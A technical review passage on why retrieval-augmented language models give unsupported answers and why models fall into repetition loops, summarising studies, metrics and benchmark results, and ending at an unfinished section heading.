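Instructions to abstain are also less useful when a passage contains a wrong answer. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), Mohammadi replaced the correct answer in a passage with a plausible false one and placed that passage among four without an answer. Mohammadi reports that the instructions worked well when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. A sufficiency check might not help either, because a context can contain enough to support a false answer.

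Training a model to say "I don't know" has had mixed results. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 2,000 questions, replacing the answer with "I don't know" for 400 that had insufficient context. On Musique, the fine-tuned model abstained 2.2% of the time, down from 11.8% before fine-tuning, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. A model trained only on ordinary answers never abstained, so the 400 examples seem to have helped somewhat, but not enough to offset the effect of the other 1,600.

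Training a model specifically to abstain can have a much stronger effect. In Thakur and colleagues' test, a small model, Trust-Align 3B, correctly abstained on 89.3% of unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it was built from. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. Other models in the test showed a similar trade-off without this training, which suggests that the training made the model more cautious but no better at distinguishing unanswerable questions from answerable ones.

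Searching again seems to avoid the problem, since it might find the missing fact. *Meet the researcher fighting AI hallucinations at Google Cloud* (Morange, 2026) describes a Google product that keeps searching until the context is sufficient. A co-author of *Sufficient Context* worked on the product. The article gives no error rates.

When Thakur and colleagues let models request up to two more rounds of search, correct abstention on unanswerable questions fell from 56.4% to 46.4%, and accuracy on answerable questions rose by only 0.8 points. After one search, GPT-OSS 120B correctly abstained on a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube. After searching again, it found a passage about Magma Cubes and answered from that. The extra searches left almost no additional questions unanswered, but about ten more of every 100 unanswerable questions received an unsupported answer or a premise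 denial.

This test probably understates the benefit of further searches, because the first search had already found the target passage for 91% of the answerable questions. Further searches should help more when the answer is spread across several documents. Xie and colleagues allowed o4-mini up to 19 rounds of search and found that its accuracy rose most with the first round and peaked at around seven, while it correctly abstained less and less often. A system that searches repeatedly therefore still needs a rule for when to stop and report that it has not found the answer. Haque and colleagues' system, for example, returns an apology when no answer passes its checks.

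## When the answer departs from the evidence retrieved

Suppose the search puts the archive page naming Edwin Marlow as the bridge's designer in the prompt, but the museum's system still answers "Thomas Pell". A better search would not have prevented this error, because the system already had the right passage.

Several faults could produce the wrong name. The model may have learned Pell's name in training and used it despite the passage. Another passage, perhaps from an old guidebook, may credit Pell. The archive page may sit in the middle of a long prompt, where the model makes little use of it. The model may combine facts wrongly, for instance by taking the engineer of a neighbouring bridge from the same page. Or it may write a name it learned in training and cite the archive page anyway. The visitor sees the same wrong name in each case, but the remedies differ. Moving the archive page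 to the top of the prompt might help if the model overlooked it, but probably not if the model relies on what it learned in training.

According to *SoK*, models often ignore relevant information in the middle of a long input. Researchers call this problem "lost in the middle", after a 2024 paper by Nelson Liu and colleagues. An experimenter can isolate the effect by moving the passage that contains the answer while leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. The 2024 paper tested models that are now old. In Vectara's newer summarising test, models also produced more unsupported content for longer articles, but longer articles contain more facts to get wrong, so that result is weak evidence about the effect of position.

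### Tracing an answer part by part

In *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG* (April 2026), Elchafei, Swain and colleagues tried to separate failures to find evidence from failures to use it. They split each question into facets, smaller questions that the answer depends on. For example, one question asks which Oklahoma player in the 1951 Sugar Bowl, an American football game, later won the Heisman Trophy. Its first facet asks which Oklahoma player took part in the game, and its second asks whether Billy Vessels won the trophy. The study's 1,500 medical questions produced 11,007 facets, and its 3,000 questions from HotpotQA produced 24,039.

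The system retrieved five passages for each facet. GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash then answered it in three conditions. Under strict grounding, the model had to answer only from the passages or reply that there was no answer. Under soft grounding, it could combine the passages with its own knowledge. In the third condition, it answered closed-book. A separate model estimated how well each passage supported the answer:

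support = P(passage entails answer) − P(passage contradicts answer)

Elchafei and colleagues then sorted the facets into five categories, mainly by comparing the three conditions.

| Category | Definition | Medical | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | The search finds nothing relevant, and strict grounding gives no answer | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| Misalignment | The passages are on topic but contradict or don't support the answer | 7.5% | 0.7% |
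| Overridden | The search finds relevant passages; strict grounding fails, but soft grounding or closed-book answering succeeds | 28.4% | 42.3% |
| Helpful | Closed-book answering fails, but strict grounding succeeds | 38.1% | 37.6% |
| Robust | All three conditions give a correct answer | 19.0% | 13.6% |

Models overrode the retrieved evidence four times as often as the evidence was missing on the medical questions, and seven times as often on HotpotQA. Elchafei and colleagues conclude that hallucination in retrieval systems comes mainly from how models use evidence, and much less from failed searches. They also note that on harder HotpotQA questions, the share of missing evidence stayed at about 6%, while the share of facets that retrieval helped fell to about 35%.

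The categories are too loose to support that conclusion. By definition, the model answered an "overridden" facet successfully in at least one condition that allowed it to use its own knowledge, so 28.4% and 42.3% are not rates of wrong answers. In the football example, the model gave no answer to either facet under strict grounding, but correctly named Vessels in the other two conditions. The paper labels both facets as overridden, but explains that the evidence retrieved for the second did not fully support the answer, so the model was filling a gap in that evidence more than ignoring it.

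The figures for missing evidence are doubtful too. On the medical questions, the failure rate was 20.6% for Gemini, 0.2% for GPT-4o mini and 0.1% for Llama. All three models used the same facets and search method, so they should have received the same passages. The difference must therefore come largely from how the models responded, although the category is supposed to describe the search.

The three conditions provide some causal evidence. Comparing soft grounding with closed-book answering shows the effect of adding passages, and comparing strict with soft grounding shows the effect of the instruction. But neither comparison shows whether the model took a particular answer from a passage or from its training. A more direct test would change the fact in the passage, for example by replacing Marlow's name with another, and check whether the answer changed.

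The scores for complete answers are easier to interpret. They use F1, which here measures word overlap between an answer and the reference. On HotpotQA questions of medium difficulty, GPT-4o mini scored 0.504 closed-book, 0.501 with strict grounding and 0.699 with soft grounding. On complex medical questions, Gemini scored 0.340, 0.176 and 0.357, in the same order. Passages helped most when the model could add its own knowledge, and strict grounding could be worse than no retrieval. Some of that loss comes from cautious replies of "no answer", which score zero, as wrong answers do.

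According to the paper's summary, strict grounding did worse than no retrieval in 30% of cases. However, the figure of about 30% in its results section is for soft grounding, and is the share of questions whose answers got worse. The averages support the claim that grounding can make answers worse, but the 30% is not a reliable estimate for either method.

### Inside the network

In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) looked for the same conflict in a model's internal computations. They studied cases where the retrieved text was accurate and relevant, using Llama 2 7B and the hand-marked responses in RAGTruth.

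A language model processes each token through a series of layers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network transforms the result. The heads and the network both add their output to a running representation of the token, called the residual stream. Feed-forward networks appear to store much of the model's parametric knowledge. Some attention heads, called copying heads, specialise in carrying information forward from an earlier token so that the model can reproduce it.

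Sun and colleagues scored each attention head on how well the model used the text that the head had picked out. They took the 10% of passage tokens to which the head gave the most attention, averaged their representations into a vector e, and compared it with the representation x of the token the model was writing:

context score = (e · x) / (‖e‖ ‖x‖)

The score is high when the model writes something close in meaning to the text that the head attended to.

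A second score estimates how much stored knowledge each feed-forward network adds. Sun and colleagues converted the residual stream into a next-token distribution immediately before and after the network, and measured the difference between the two:

knowledge score = JSD(q_before, q_after)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. If the residual stream favoured "Marlow" before a late layer and "Pell" after it, that layer would have a high knowledge score.

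Sun and colleagues found that 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had higher context scores in faithful responses than in hallucinated ones. The heads with the largest differences tended to be copying heads, although the correlation was moderate (0.41). In hallucinated responses, the feed-forward networks in later layers contributed more. The heads usually attended to the right text, and the more common failure was that the model lost that information while writing.

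Researchers tested whether copying heads and late feed-forward networks affect the output by adding noise to the heads' attention and amplifying the networks that correlated with hallucination. Both changes reduced the probability the model gave to faithful responses more than the same changes to other heads and networks did. This shows that the components matter for writing a faithful answer, but not that they cause most unsupported claims, because disrupting any part that a task needs will worsen performance.

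Sun and colleagues also intervened in the opposite direction. While the model wrote, software calculated a hallucination score for each token:

hallucination score = α × knowledge scores − β × context scores

The software added up the scores of the selected networks and heads, using positive weights α and β learned from examples. If the total passed a threshold, the software strengthened the copying heads and weakened the late feed-forward networks. GPT-4o rated the resulting answers more truthful overall, which is better evidence for the causal account. But the paper claims only that the method reduces hallucinations "to a certain extent".

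The same scores can detect hallucinations after the model has finished its answer. For Llama 2 7B on RAGTruth, the better version of the detector ranked a hallucinated response above a faithful one about 75% of the time, compared with 73% for RAGAS, which doesn't need access to the model's internals. On a second dataset the detector's lead was larger, at 79% against 71% for the best alternative. The internal signals are therefore informative, but they are far from a complete explanation of hallucination, since the detector still misranks a fifth to a quarter of such pairs.

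When Llama had already learned the right answer, its copying heads used the retrieved passage more accurately, and its late feed-forward networks added less than when it hallucinated. This complicates the idea that strong memories override the passages. The risk of departing from a passage may be greatest where the model's knowledge is incomplete or wrong. Similarly, models without search fabricated more about real but obscure works than about invented ones.

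In a later study, Hu and colleagues give a somewhat different account. They traced each fragment of a response to the text that contributed to it by passing the output's score backwards through the network. Unsupported fragments depended more on the model's own earlier text and less on the retrieved passages. They think the model treats new information like connecting words, which depend mainly on the text just before them.

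In both accounts, the model uses the retrieved passages too little, but the accounts differ on whether it relies instead on stored knowledge or on its own previous text. Hu and colleagues did not compare their detector with ReDeEP, so their study doesn't test ReDeEP. Both studies used small Llama models, and larger current models may fail for other reasons.

### Repeated and conflicting passages

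If a model overlooks a fact in one passage, showing it the fact several times might help. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (Ross, van der Vegt and Koopman, August 2026) tested this with documents about fictional events, which the models could not have learned about in training. The documents imitated news stories, blogs, encyclopedia articles, corporate texts and social media posts. Each had to contain enough information for GPT-4o to answer the question from that document alone.

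Four small models answered 1,900 questions with one document, several exact copies of it, several paraphrases of it, or documents from different genres.

| Correct answers | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Gemma 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 1.7% | 3.4% | 2.1% | 4.0% |
| One document | 53.2% | 69.6% | 72.6% | 68.9% |
| Five copies | 52.5% | 66.3% | 72.1% | 68.2% |
| Five paraphrases | 56.7% | 67.3% | 71.6% | 67.7% |
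| Five genres | 77.2% | 86.9% | 87.8% | 80.1% |

With one document, the models failed on 27–47% of the questions, even though the document contained the answer and they had no competing knowledge or conflicting passage. Small models can evidently get a fact wrong by misreading the text, so parametric knowledge may not explain every such error.

Documents from five genres raised accuracy by 11–24 percentage points, while copies and paraphrases made little difference. To check whether the gain came only from more explicit answers in the extra documents, Ross and colleagues selected 252 questions for which no document used the wording of the reference answer. Llama 8B's accuracy still rose from 41.7% with one document to 64.7% with documents from five genres, compared with 42.9% with five copies.

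Ross and colleagues conclude that models benefit from diversity itself, but some genres were also much easier to read. Averaged over the models, accuracy was 80% with a single encyclopedia article and 53% with a single social media post. Adding genres makes it more likely that at least one document is clear. With one encyclopedia article, Gemma answered 82.4% of questions correctly, which is no worse than its result with all five genres, though the two sets of questions differed slightly. Choosing the clearest document might therefore work about as well as choosing a varied set.

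The experiment does not show how repetition affects confidence. Ross and colleagues used fictional facts partly so that any confidence in the answer would have to come from the documents, but they report only whether the answers were correct.

A common way to check a model's answer is to ask the same question several times and trust the answer if the responses agree, but this can mislead in retrieval systems. Julka (2026), in *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path*, drew five answers per question from two such systems. In 42% of one system's errors and 59% of the other's, all five answers were the same. Agreement is weak evidence that an answer is right when every attempt starts from the same faulty search result.

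Repetition seems to matter more when passages contradict each other. Ross and colleagues cite a 2026 study of invented entities by Schuster, Gautam and Markert, in which repeating a single source word for word swayed models as strongly as real agreement among several sources. They also cite 2024 work by Wan, Wallace and Klein, who found that models choose between conflicting passages mainly by relevance to the question and largely ignore signs of credibility, such as who published the text. If three websites had copied the guidebook's mistaken claim about Pell, they might outweigh the archive page. Removing duplicates before assembling the prompt would reduce this risk and, judging by the results with fictional facts, lose almost no accuracy.

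A misleading passage can also replace knowledge that was correct. One HotpotQA question asks about the national descent of a particular Grand Vizier of the Ottoman Empire. GPT-4o mini correctly answered "Serb" closed-book, but changed its answer to "Bosnian" when it had passages to read. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) defines a measure for this, the parametric override rate:

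POR = |E| / |W|

W is the set of questions that the model answers correctly from its own knowledge, and E is the subset of W that it gets wrong when given passages. If a model answers 80 questions correctly on its own and gets 12 of them wrong with passages, the rate is 15%. "Override" here means that the passages displaced the model's knowledge, whereas Elchafei and colleagues use "overridden evidence" to mean that the model's knowledge displaced the passages. A developer who makes a model follow its passages more closely may reduce the second problem and increase the first.

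### Errors in legal and news products

Commercial products that search trusted collections make these errors too. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues put about 200 legal questions to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. They counted a response as a hallucination if it made a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. The tools hallucinated on 17–33% of the questions. GPT-4, used without a legal database, did worse, so retrieval probably helped. The definition includes true answers that cite the wrong case, which matters to a lawyer who must rely on the citation in court. The definition doesn't distinguish failed searches from cases where the model misread what it found. The tools have also changed since the test.

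*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC, examined how AI assistants answer questions about the news. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, including "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Each broadcaster asked the assistants to use that broadcaster's reporting where possible. Journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, editorialising and the separation of opinion from fact. The accompanying *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) describes a significant issue as something that could materially mislead the user.

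The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. This made Gemini's answers much harder to check, but they were apparently wrong no more often than the others', since every assistant had accuracy problems in roughly a fifth of its answers.

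The test itself may have contributed to Gemini's sourcing problems. When the American broadcaster NPR asked it to use NPR sources, Gemini wrote that its points came from NPR but listed 11 sources, none of them from NPR. The EBU suggests that Gemini may have followed the instruction only by naming NPR in its answer. Users who don't name a preferred source might see fewer of these false attributions.

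The 45% includes answers that were accurate but lacked links or context, so it is not a hallucination rate. The accuracy problems also had different causes. Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. That answer was faithful to its source, but the source was a BBC article from 2006. By contrast, ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope in May 2025, although the page it cited included the news that Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot made the same mistake in an answer that also gave the date of Francis's death.

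Other answers combined or altered facts from real sources. Gemini wrote that American tariffs applied to "fentanyl-related items", while the White House page it cited described the tariffs as punishment for failing to act against fentanyl trafficking. ChatGPT attributed to Volodymyr Zelensky a remark that its source correctly attributed to a Ukrainian minister. Asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity produced two quotations that the journalists could not find anywhere and changed the wording of a third. Quotations are a fairly clear test of faithfulness because anyone can compare them with the source. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with those quotations.

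Journalists at the Finnish broadcaster Yle called references "ceremonial citations" when they gave an impression of research but didn't support the claims. HalluHard found the same problem.

The assistants seem to have improved before the 2025 test. The share of BBC-assessed answers with significant issues fell from 51% in the first round, which used answers from December 2024, to 37% in the second. The samples were small (362 and 237 answers), and the method changed slightly. However, the first round used paid versions of several assistants, while the second used only free ones, which would tend to hide an improvement.

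Two tests from August 2026 covered newer chatbots. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports on a test by NPR and NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, using false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries shown above search results did worse. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that several models repeated false claims both before and after it published articles about those claims. A chatbot can therefore give a wrong answer even when a correct page is on the web, though either the search or the writing could be at fault. Both tests deliberately used false claims, so they can't show whether the EBU's 45% would be lower today.

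### Repairing an answer after it is written

A system can also check a finished answer against the retrieved passages and fix the claims they don't support. If the museum's system has written "Thomas Pell designed the bridge", it could delete the sentence, but then the answer wouldn't tell the visitor who designed the bridge. It could use the archive's sentence about Marlow instead, which is accurate but may not fit the surrounding text. Or a model could rewrite the sentence as "Edwin Marlow designed the bridge", though rewriting could introduce a new mistake.

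Mulakkayala and colleagues compared these repair methods and found that deletion removed the most unsupported content but also the most text. To replace a failed claim, their software looked for the piece of source text that shared the most words with it. To rewrite a claim, it used a small language model and rejected any version that contained a number, date or name missing from the source. Replacements and rewrites both had to pass the verifier, and the system deleted the claim if no version passed.

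Because of these checks, all three methods relied heavily on deletion. Of 3,014 claims that failed the first check, the replacement method deleted 75% and the rewriting method 54%. As scored by one judge model, replacement reduced the share of answers with unsupported content by about 32 percentage points, a smaller reduction than deletion achieved but a larger one than rewriting.

Rewriting worked well on an answer with the instruction to scroll down to the "Default browser section", which was named the "Web browser section" in the source. Rewriting corrected the name, while deletion removed a step that the user needed. Replacement could go badly wrong, as in a restaurant description where it swapped a partly unsupported claim about the "classy and casual" ambiance for a sentence from the source about a confusing menu. The new sentence was fully faithful to the source, so the change would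 raise a faithfulness score, but the reader lost the description of the ambiance.

Repair also changed answers that may not have needed it. Human annotators had found no unsupported content in 176 of the 916 answers, yet the system edited 83.5% of those 176. Deletion removed about a quarter of their text, replacement about 13% and rewriting 10%. Some edits may have removed errors that the annotators missed, but the verifier flags so many supported claims that much of the lost text was probably sound. The detector that selected answers for repair also missed 203 of the 943 answers with marked errors, so the system left those unchanged.

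## Why models repeat themselves and how repetition is measured

A model can get stuck repeating true sentences, which fact-checking would not catch, so repetition has to be measured separately. It also has its own causes, and developers have ways to reduce it without retrieving documents.

### Three kinds of loop

*When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* describes three kinds of loop in Google's Gemma 4 family of open models, which often fail on long factual lists. In a tight loop, the model repeats a short run of tokens until it reaches the length limit. In a soft loop, the list numbers keep rising but the entries stop changing. When the researchers asked one small model for the 88 constellations, it gave 47 mostly correct entries and then wrote "Volans" 41 times. In a doom loop, the model keeps expressing doubt about the same point, such as the title of a television episode,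 and revising it, often in new words each time.

Software can find a tight loop by looking for an exact repeat at the end of the output, and a soft loop by removing the list numbers and comparing the lines. A doom loop may contain no repeated string. The researchers' detector covers only tight and soft loops. When people checked 81 outputs, 88% of the ones the detector had flagged contained a loop, and it had caught 82% of the loops.

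### Counting repeated phrases

The usual measure of repetition within a text is seq-rep-n, which Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, used to compare models with people. It is the share of a text's n-grams, or runs of n consecutive tokens, that are not new:

seq-rep-n = 1 − (distinct n-grams / all n-grams)

If "the cat sat on the mat" is written twice and each word counts as a token, the 12 tokens contain nine 4-grams. Three of them ("the cat sat on", "cat sat on the" and "sat on the mat") occur twice, so only six are distinct, and seq-rep-4 is 1 − 6/9 = 0.33. A third copy adds six more 4-grams but no new ones, which raises the score to 0.6, and ten copies raise it to 0.89. Scores are therefore comparable only between texts of similar length. In Welleck and colleagues' test, 43% of the n-grams in a model's greedy continuations were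 repeats, compared with 0.5% in human continuations.

Self-BLEU measures repetition across texts. BLEU, a score from machine translation, rates a text by how many of its n-grams also occur in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU uses a model's other outputs as the references, so a high score means the outputs resemble each other. Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 write 5,000 passages with each decoding method and scored 1,000 of them, each against the other 4,999. Greedy decoding scored 0.50, nucleus sampling 0.32 and human text 0.31.

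The two measures can give opposite results. If a model writes 100 guides and each gets stuck on a different sentence, seq-rep-n will be high but self-BLEU may be low. If all 100 open with the same paragraph and none loops, the reverse is true. Both measures miss reworded repetition. "The bridge opened in 1879" and "It has carried traffic since 1879" have no 4-gram in common, so a doom loop of reworded sentences can score close to zero. Both also penalize legitimate repetition, such as the recurring digits 142857 in the decimal expansion of 1/7. A good score doesn't guarantee good writing either. Sampling from GPT-2's full distribution gave a self-BLEU of 0.28, lower than for human text, but the passages were often incoherent.

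Many studies instead report the share of outputs that contain a loop, but their definitions of a loop vary. Pipis and colleagues require a run of 30 tokens to appear at least 20 times. In the Gemma study, a run of five tokens counts if it occurs three times in a row at the end of the output. Those researchers applied two detectors to the same 400 outputs from another model, Qwen3.5-4B. One flagged 181 and the other 74, so loop rates from different studies should not be ranked against each other.

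### Why the most probable text repeats

One explanation for loops is that greedy decoding and beam search look for the most probable text, and the most probable text is repetitive. Holtzman and colleagues tested this by changing only the decoding method. They counted a passage of up to 200 tokens as a loop if it ended with a phrase repeated at least three times. They also computed perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to the model. A perplexity of 12 means that the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among 12 equally likely tokens.

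| | Perplexity | Passages ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Sampling from the top 40 tokens, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |
| Human text | 12.38 | 0.28% |

The model was the same in every test, so the decoding method caused the differences, although beam search did better than greedy decoding partly because its passages were shorter. People rarely choose the most predictable next word for many words in a row, perhaps because they avoid stating the obvious. Holtzman and colleagues conclude that maximizing probability is the wrong goal for open-ended writing.

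This doesn't explain why the model gives repeated text such a high probability in the first place. Welleck and colleagues blame the training objective, which rewards a model for predicting one next token at a time and never for a good continuation as a whole. Even when their model continued human text, 62% of its top predictions were tokens from the previous 128 words, compared with 49% of the words people actually wrote next. They added a penalty to the training loss:

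loss = −log P(correct token) − α Σ log(1 − P(c))

The sum covers every earlier token c except the correct next one, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The loss grows when the model gives any of these tokens a high probability. Models trained this way repeated themselves less, even with greedy decoding or beam search. The penalty is therefore a useful remedy, but its success is weak evidence about why models repeat themselves, because penalizing repeats would probably reduce them whatever the cause.

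### How a loop strengthens itself

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, fed a model the same sentence up to 100 times in a row and recorded how probable each token in the sentence became. They used 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 made of random tokens. After a single repetition, more than 90% of the tokens were more probable than the first time. The probabilities then rose almost steadily until they levelled off.

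They call this the self-reinforcement effect. It occurred even with random tokens, but was stronger for sentences that were probable from the start. Greedy decoding produces such sentences, which helps explain why it loops so often. Sampling helps because it tends to produce less probable sentences and sometimes picks a token that breaks the pattern.

In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) found the same effect in eleven newer models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They also worked out when a model can still leave a loop. To repeat a sentence, the model must choose the same token as before at every position, so the chance of another copy is the product of the probabilities of those tokens. If a sentence has ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, the chance of one more copy is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. The chance of ten more is about 0.37, so the loop will probably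 end within ten copies.

Nucleus sampling makes loops much less likely to start, but with p = 0.9 it can also make them impossible to leave. A token with a probability of 0.99 fills the nucleus alone, so sampling discards all the alternatives. Chen and Wang call this a lock. Depending on the model, 71% to 100% of the repeated sentences and other spans they tested were locked under this setting, and none were under sampling without a cut-off.

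Locks are only part of the problem, however. With its recommended settings, Qwen3-4B looped until it reached the length limit in 59 of 360 outputs such as tables and lists. Removing the cut-off at the same temperature reduced this only to 53. Without the cut-off, a loop can end, but the chance is so small that it makes little difference within 3,000 tokens.

Loops are much easier to prevent at the start. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS & RePAIR*, generated 1,000 texts with a Llama model and found where each loop began. They replaced only the first two tokens there, choosing from the model's two most probable candidates, and let it continue. The share of repetitive texts fell from 26.6% to 10.8% with greedy decoding and from 5.9% to 0.7% with sampling. They describe the risk with a bound:

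P(long loop) ≤ R × ρ^ℓ

R is the chance of entering a loop, ρ is the highest chance of staying in it for one more step, and ℓ is the number of steps that make a loop long. With ℓ = 100, lowering ρ from 0.99 to 0.95 cuts the second factor from 0.37 to 0.006. A small change in the model can also greatly increase repetition. When Lee and colleagues pruned the model, removing parts of the network to reduce the compute it needs, the greedy repetition rate rose to about 63%, even after further training to repair the damage.

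### Training data or the trained network

Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, trace repetition to the training data. They took five collections of text, including Wikipedia articles, court opinions and medical papers, sorted each by seq-rep-2, and cut it into six parts with equal word counts. They then trained a separate GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text, and they amplified the repetition more than tenfold.

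The pattern also appeared when they trained Llama 2 7B, which had a seq-rep-2 of 47.8%, further on instructions and responses. Training on a dataset with a score of 5.5% lowered the model's score to 15.1%, while training on one with a score of 10.3%, which they had built from Wikipedia text, raised it to 54.1%. The two datasets also differ in content, so repetition in the data may not explain the whole gap. Larger models repeated less, but the gains shrank above 6.7 billion parameters, and a model with 66 billion still repeated a lot.

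A correlation in sorted data doesn't prove that repeated words in the training text cause repetitive output, so Li and colleagues also randomly hid repeated phrases from the model's attention during training. The model had to predict the next word without them, and its output became much less repetitive. The researchers argue that several earlier remedies, including Welleck and colleagues' training penalty, also work by discouraging the model from learning the repetition in its data.

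Other researchers look for the cause inside the trained network. Some attention heads, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make whatever followed it more probable. After "the cat sat on the mat. The", such a head makes "cat" more probable. Each new copy of a sentence gives these heads another example to continue, which would produce self-reinforcement. Chen and Wang note that this is the usual explanation, but their own measurements don't test it.

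The two explanations are compatible, since a network learns its induction heads from data. Li and colleagues' intervention fits both, because it reduced the model's exposure to repetition and also gave the model less training in copying from earlier text, which is what induction heads do.

Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, compared 17 existing models. The test starts with two random tokens. The model adds its most probable next token, is then given only the last two tokens, and repeats the step. Some starts end with one token repeating forever, often the newline. A model's score is the share of 96 starts that end this way.

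Several of the models were trained on the same text, The Pile. Among the smaller ones, Pythia-160m scored 43% and GPT-Neo-125m 5%, although both are transformers, the standard design for language models. Pythia-410m scored 46%, while two models of similar size with other designs, RWKV and Mamba, scored 1% each. Pythia stayed high and GPT-Neo low across a range of sizes. This shows that training text and number of parameters together don't determine this kind of repetition. The model families also differ in, for example, how they split text into tokens and the order of their training data, and the comparison can't identify which difference matters.

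It also doesn't refute Li and colleagues, who changed the training data and measured the result. Vera Zúñiga compared Pythia-410m with a version trained on a copy of The Pile without near-duplicate documents, and the score barely changed, from 46% to 43%. But the smaller collection ran out before training ended, so the model saw much of it twice, which put some of the repetition back. The measure is also very different from ordinary use. A prompt of only nine tokens can change a model's score drastically, and nobody has shown how the score relates to seq-rep-n. On the current evidence, repetitive data seems to make a model more likely to loop, and other features of its training seem to matter too, but how much each contributes is unknown.

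### Why loops returned in reasoning models

To find out why reasoning models loop, Pipis and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each contest problem at six temperatures. With greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 looped in 76% of its answers, and a 32-billion-parameter version looped in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B, which learned from the larger QwQ-32B, looped in 51% of its answers to the hardest problems but 13% of its answers to the easiest.

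A small model loops far more than the teacher it learned from. If it had learned the teacher's behaviour perfectly, it would loop no more than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a main cause. They describe two ways such errors could lead to loops.

In the first, the model takes an easy step because it has not learned the hard one. Suppose the writer of the training examples makes progress 70% of the time and restates an earlier fact 30% of the time. The step that makes progress depends on the problem, and the model has not learned which of five candidates is right. Training loss is then lowest when the model gives each candidate a probability of 0.7/5 = 0.14 and the restatement 0.3. Greedy decoding therefore chooses the restatement every time, although the examples usually made progress. In general, if the easy step has probability p and the model can't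 distinguish the right step from n − 1 others, the right step gets only (1 − p)/n.

Pipis and colleagues reproduced this with small models that had to find a path through a graph with five branches, using the same 70% and 30%. Something similar seems to happen with real problems. In one answer, OpenThinker3-1.5B kept restating how to form a two-letter word. When the researchers gave QwQ-32B the same unfinished answer, it made substantial progress.

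The second way needs no hard step. If several steps are equally good, small errors in learning will make the model give one of them a slightly higher probability. When a similar choice comes up later, the same kind of step is again slightly more probable, so greedy decoding picks it again and may return to where it started. In another answer, the model made a mistake, reached a contradiction, started over and made the same mistake several times.

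A higher temperature breaks up both patterns, which is why many developers recommend it. But it doesn't correct what the model has learned. At high temperatures, OpenThinker3 rarely looped but still wrote much longer answers than its teacher.

*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoopBench, a benchmark of 700 tasks designed to provoke loops. The tasks are of seven types, including long division, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and logical paradoxes. The paper distinguishes numerical loops, which repeat digits, from statement loops, which repeat sentences.

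| Share of LoopBench answers (%) | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1 | 44.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 19.1 | 37.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.0 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.0 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4 | 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, not a reasoning model | 19.0 | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning | 4.4 | 0.3 |

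Numerical loops occurred in every kind of model, but statement loops occurred mainly in open reasoning models. The rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because Duan and colleagues chose tasks that cause loops. The 7B model at the top of the table looped on only 6.7% of the problems from the 2025 edition of the contest that Pipis and colleagues used. All these models have newer successors.

Duan and colleagues found no significant relation between a model's size and how often it loops, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. Separating the two kinds of loop resolves much of the conflict. In both Qwen families in the table, statement loops were rarer in larger models, but numerical loops were not. Pipis and colleagues tested models on contest problems, where sentences are more likely to repeat than long strings of digits.

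A statement loop tends to start when the model gets stuck and keeps trying. Sentences that begin with "But" or "Wait" become more frequent, and the model pays more attention to earlier sentences of the same kind. Duan and colleagues grouped sentences by their internal representations and found that the model was already cycling through the same few groups before it repeated any wording. A measure such as seq-rep-n would therefore register the problem late. Once exact repetition began, the model's next token became almost certain.

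### Penalties on repeated tokens

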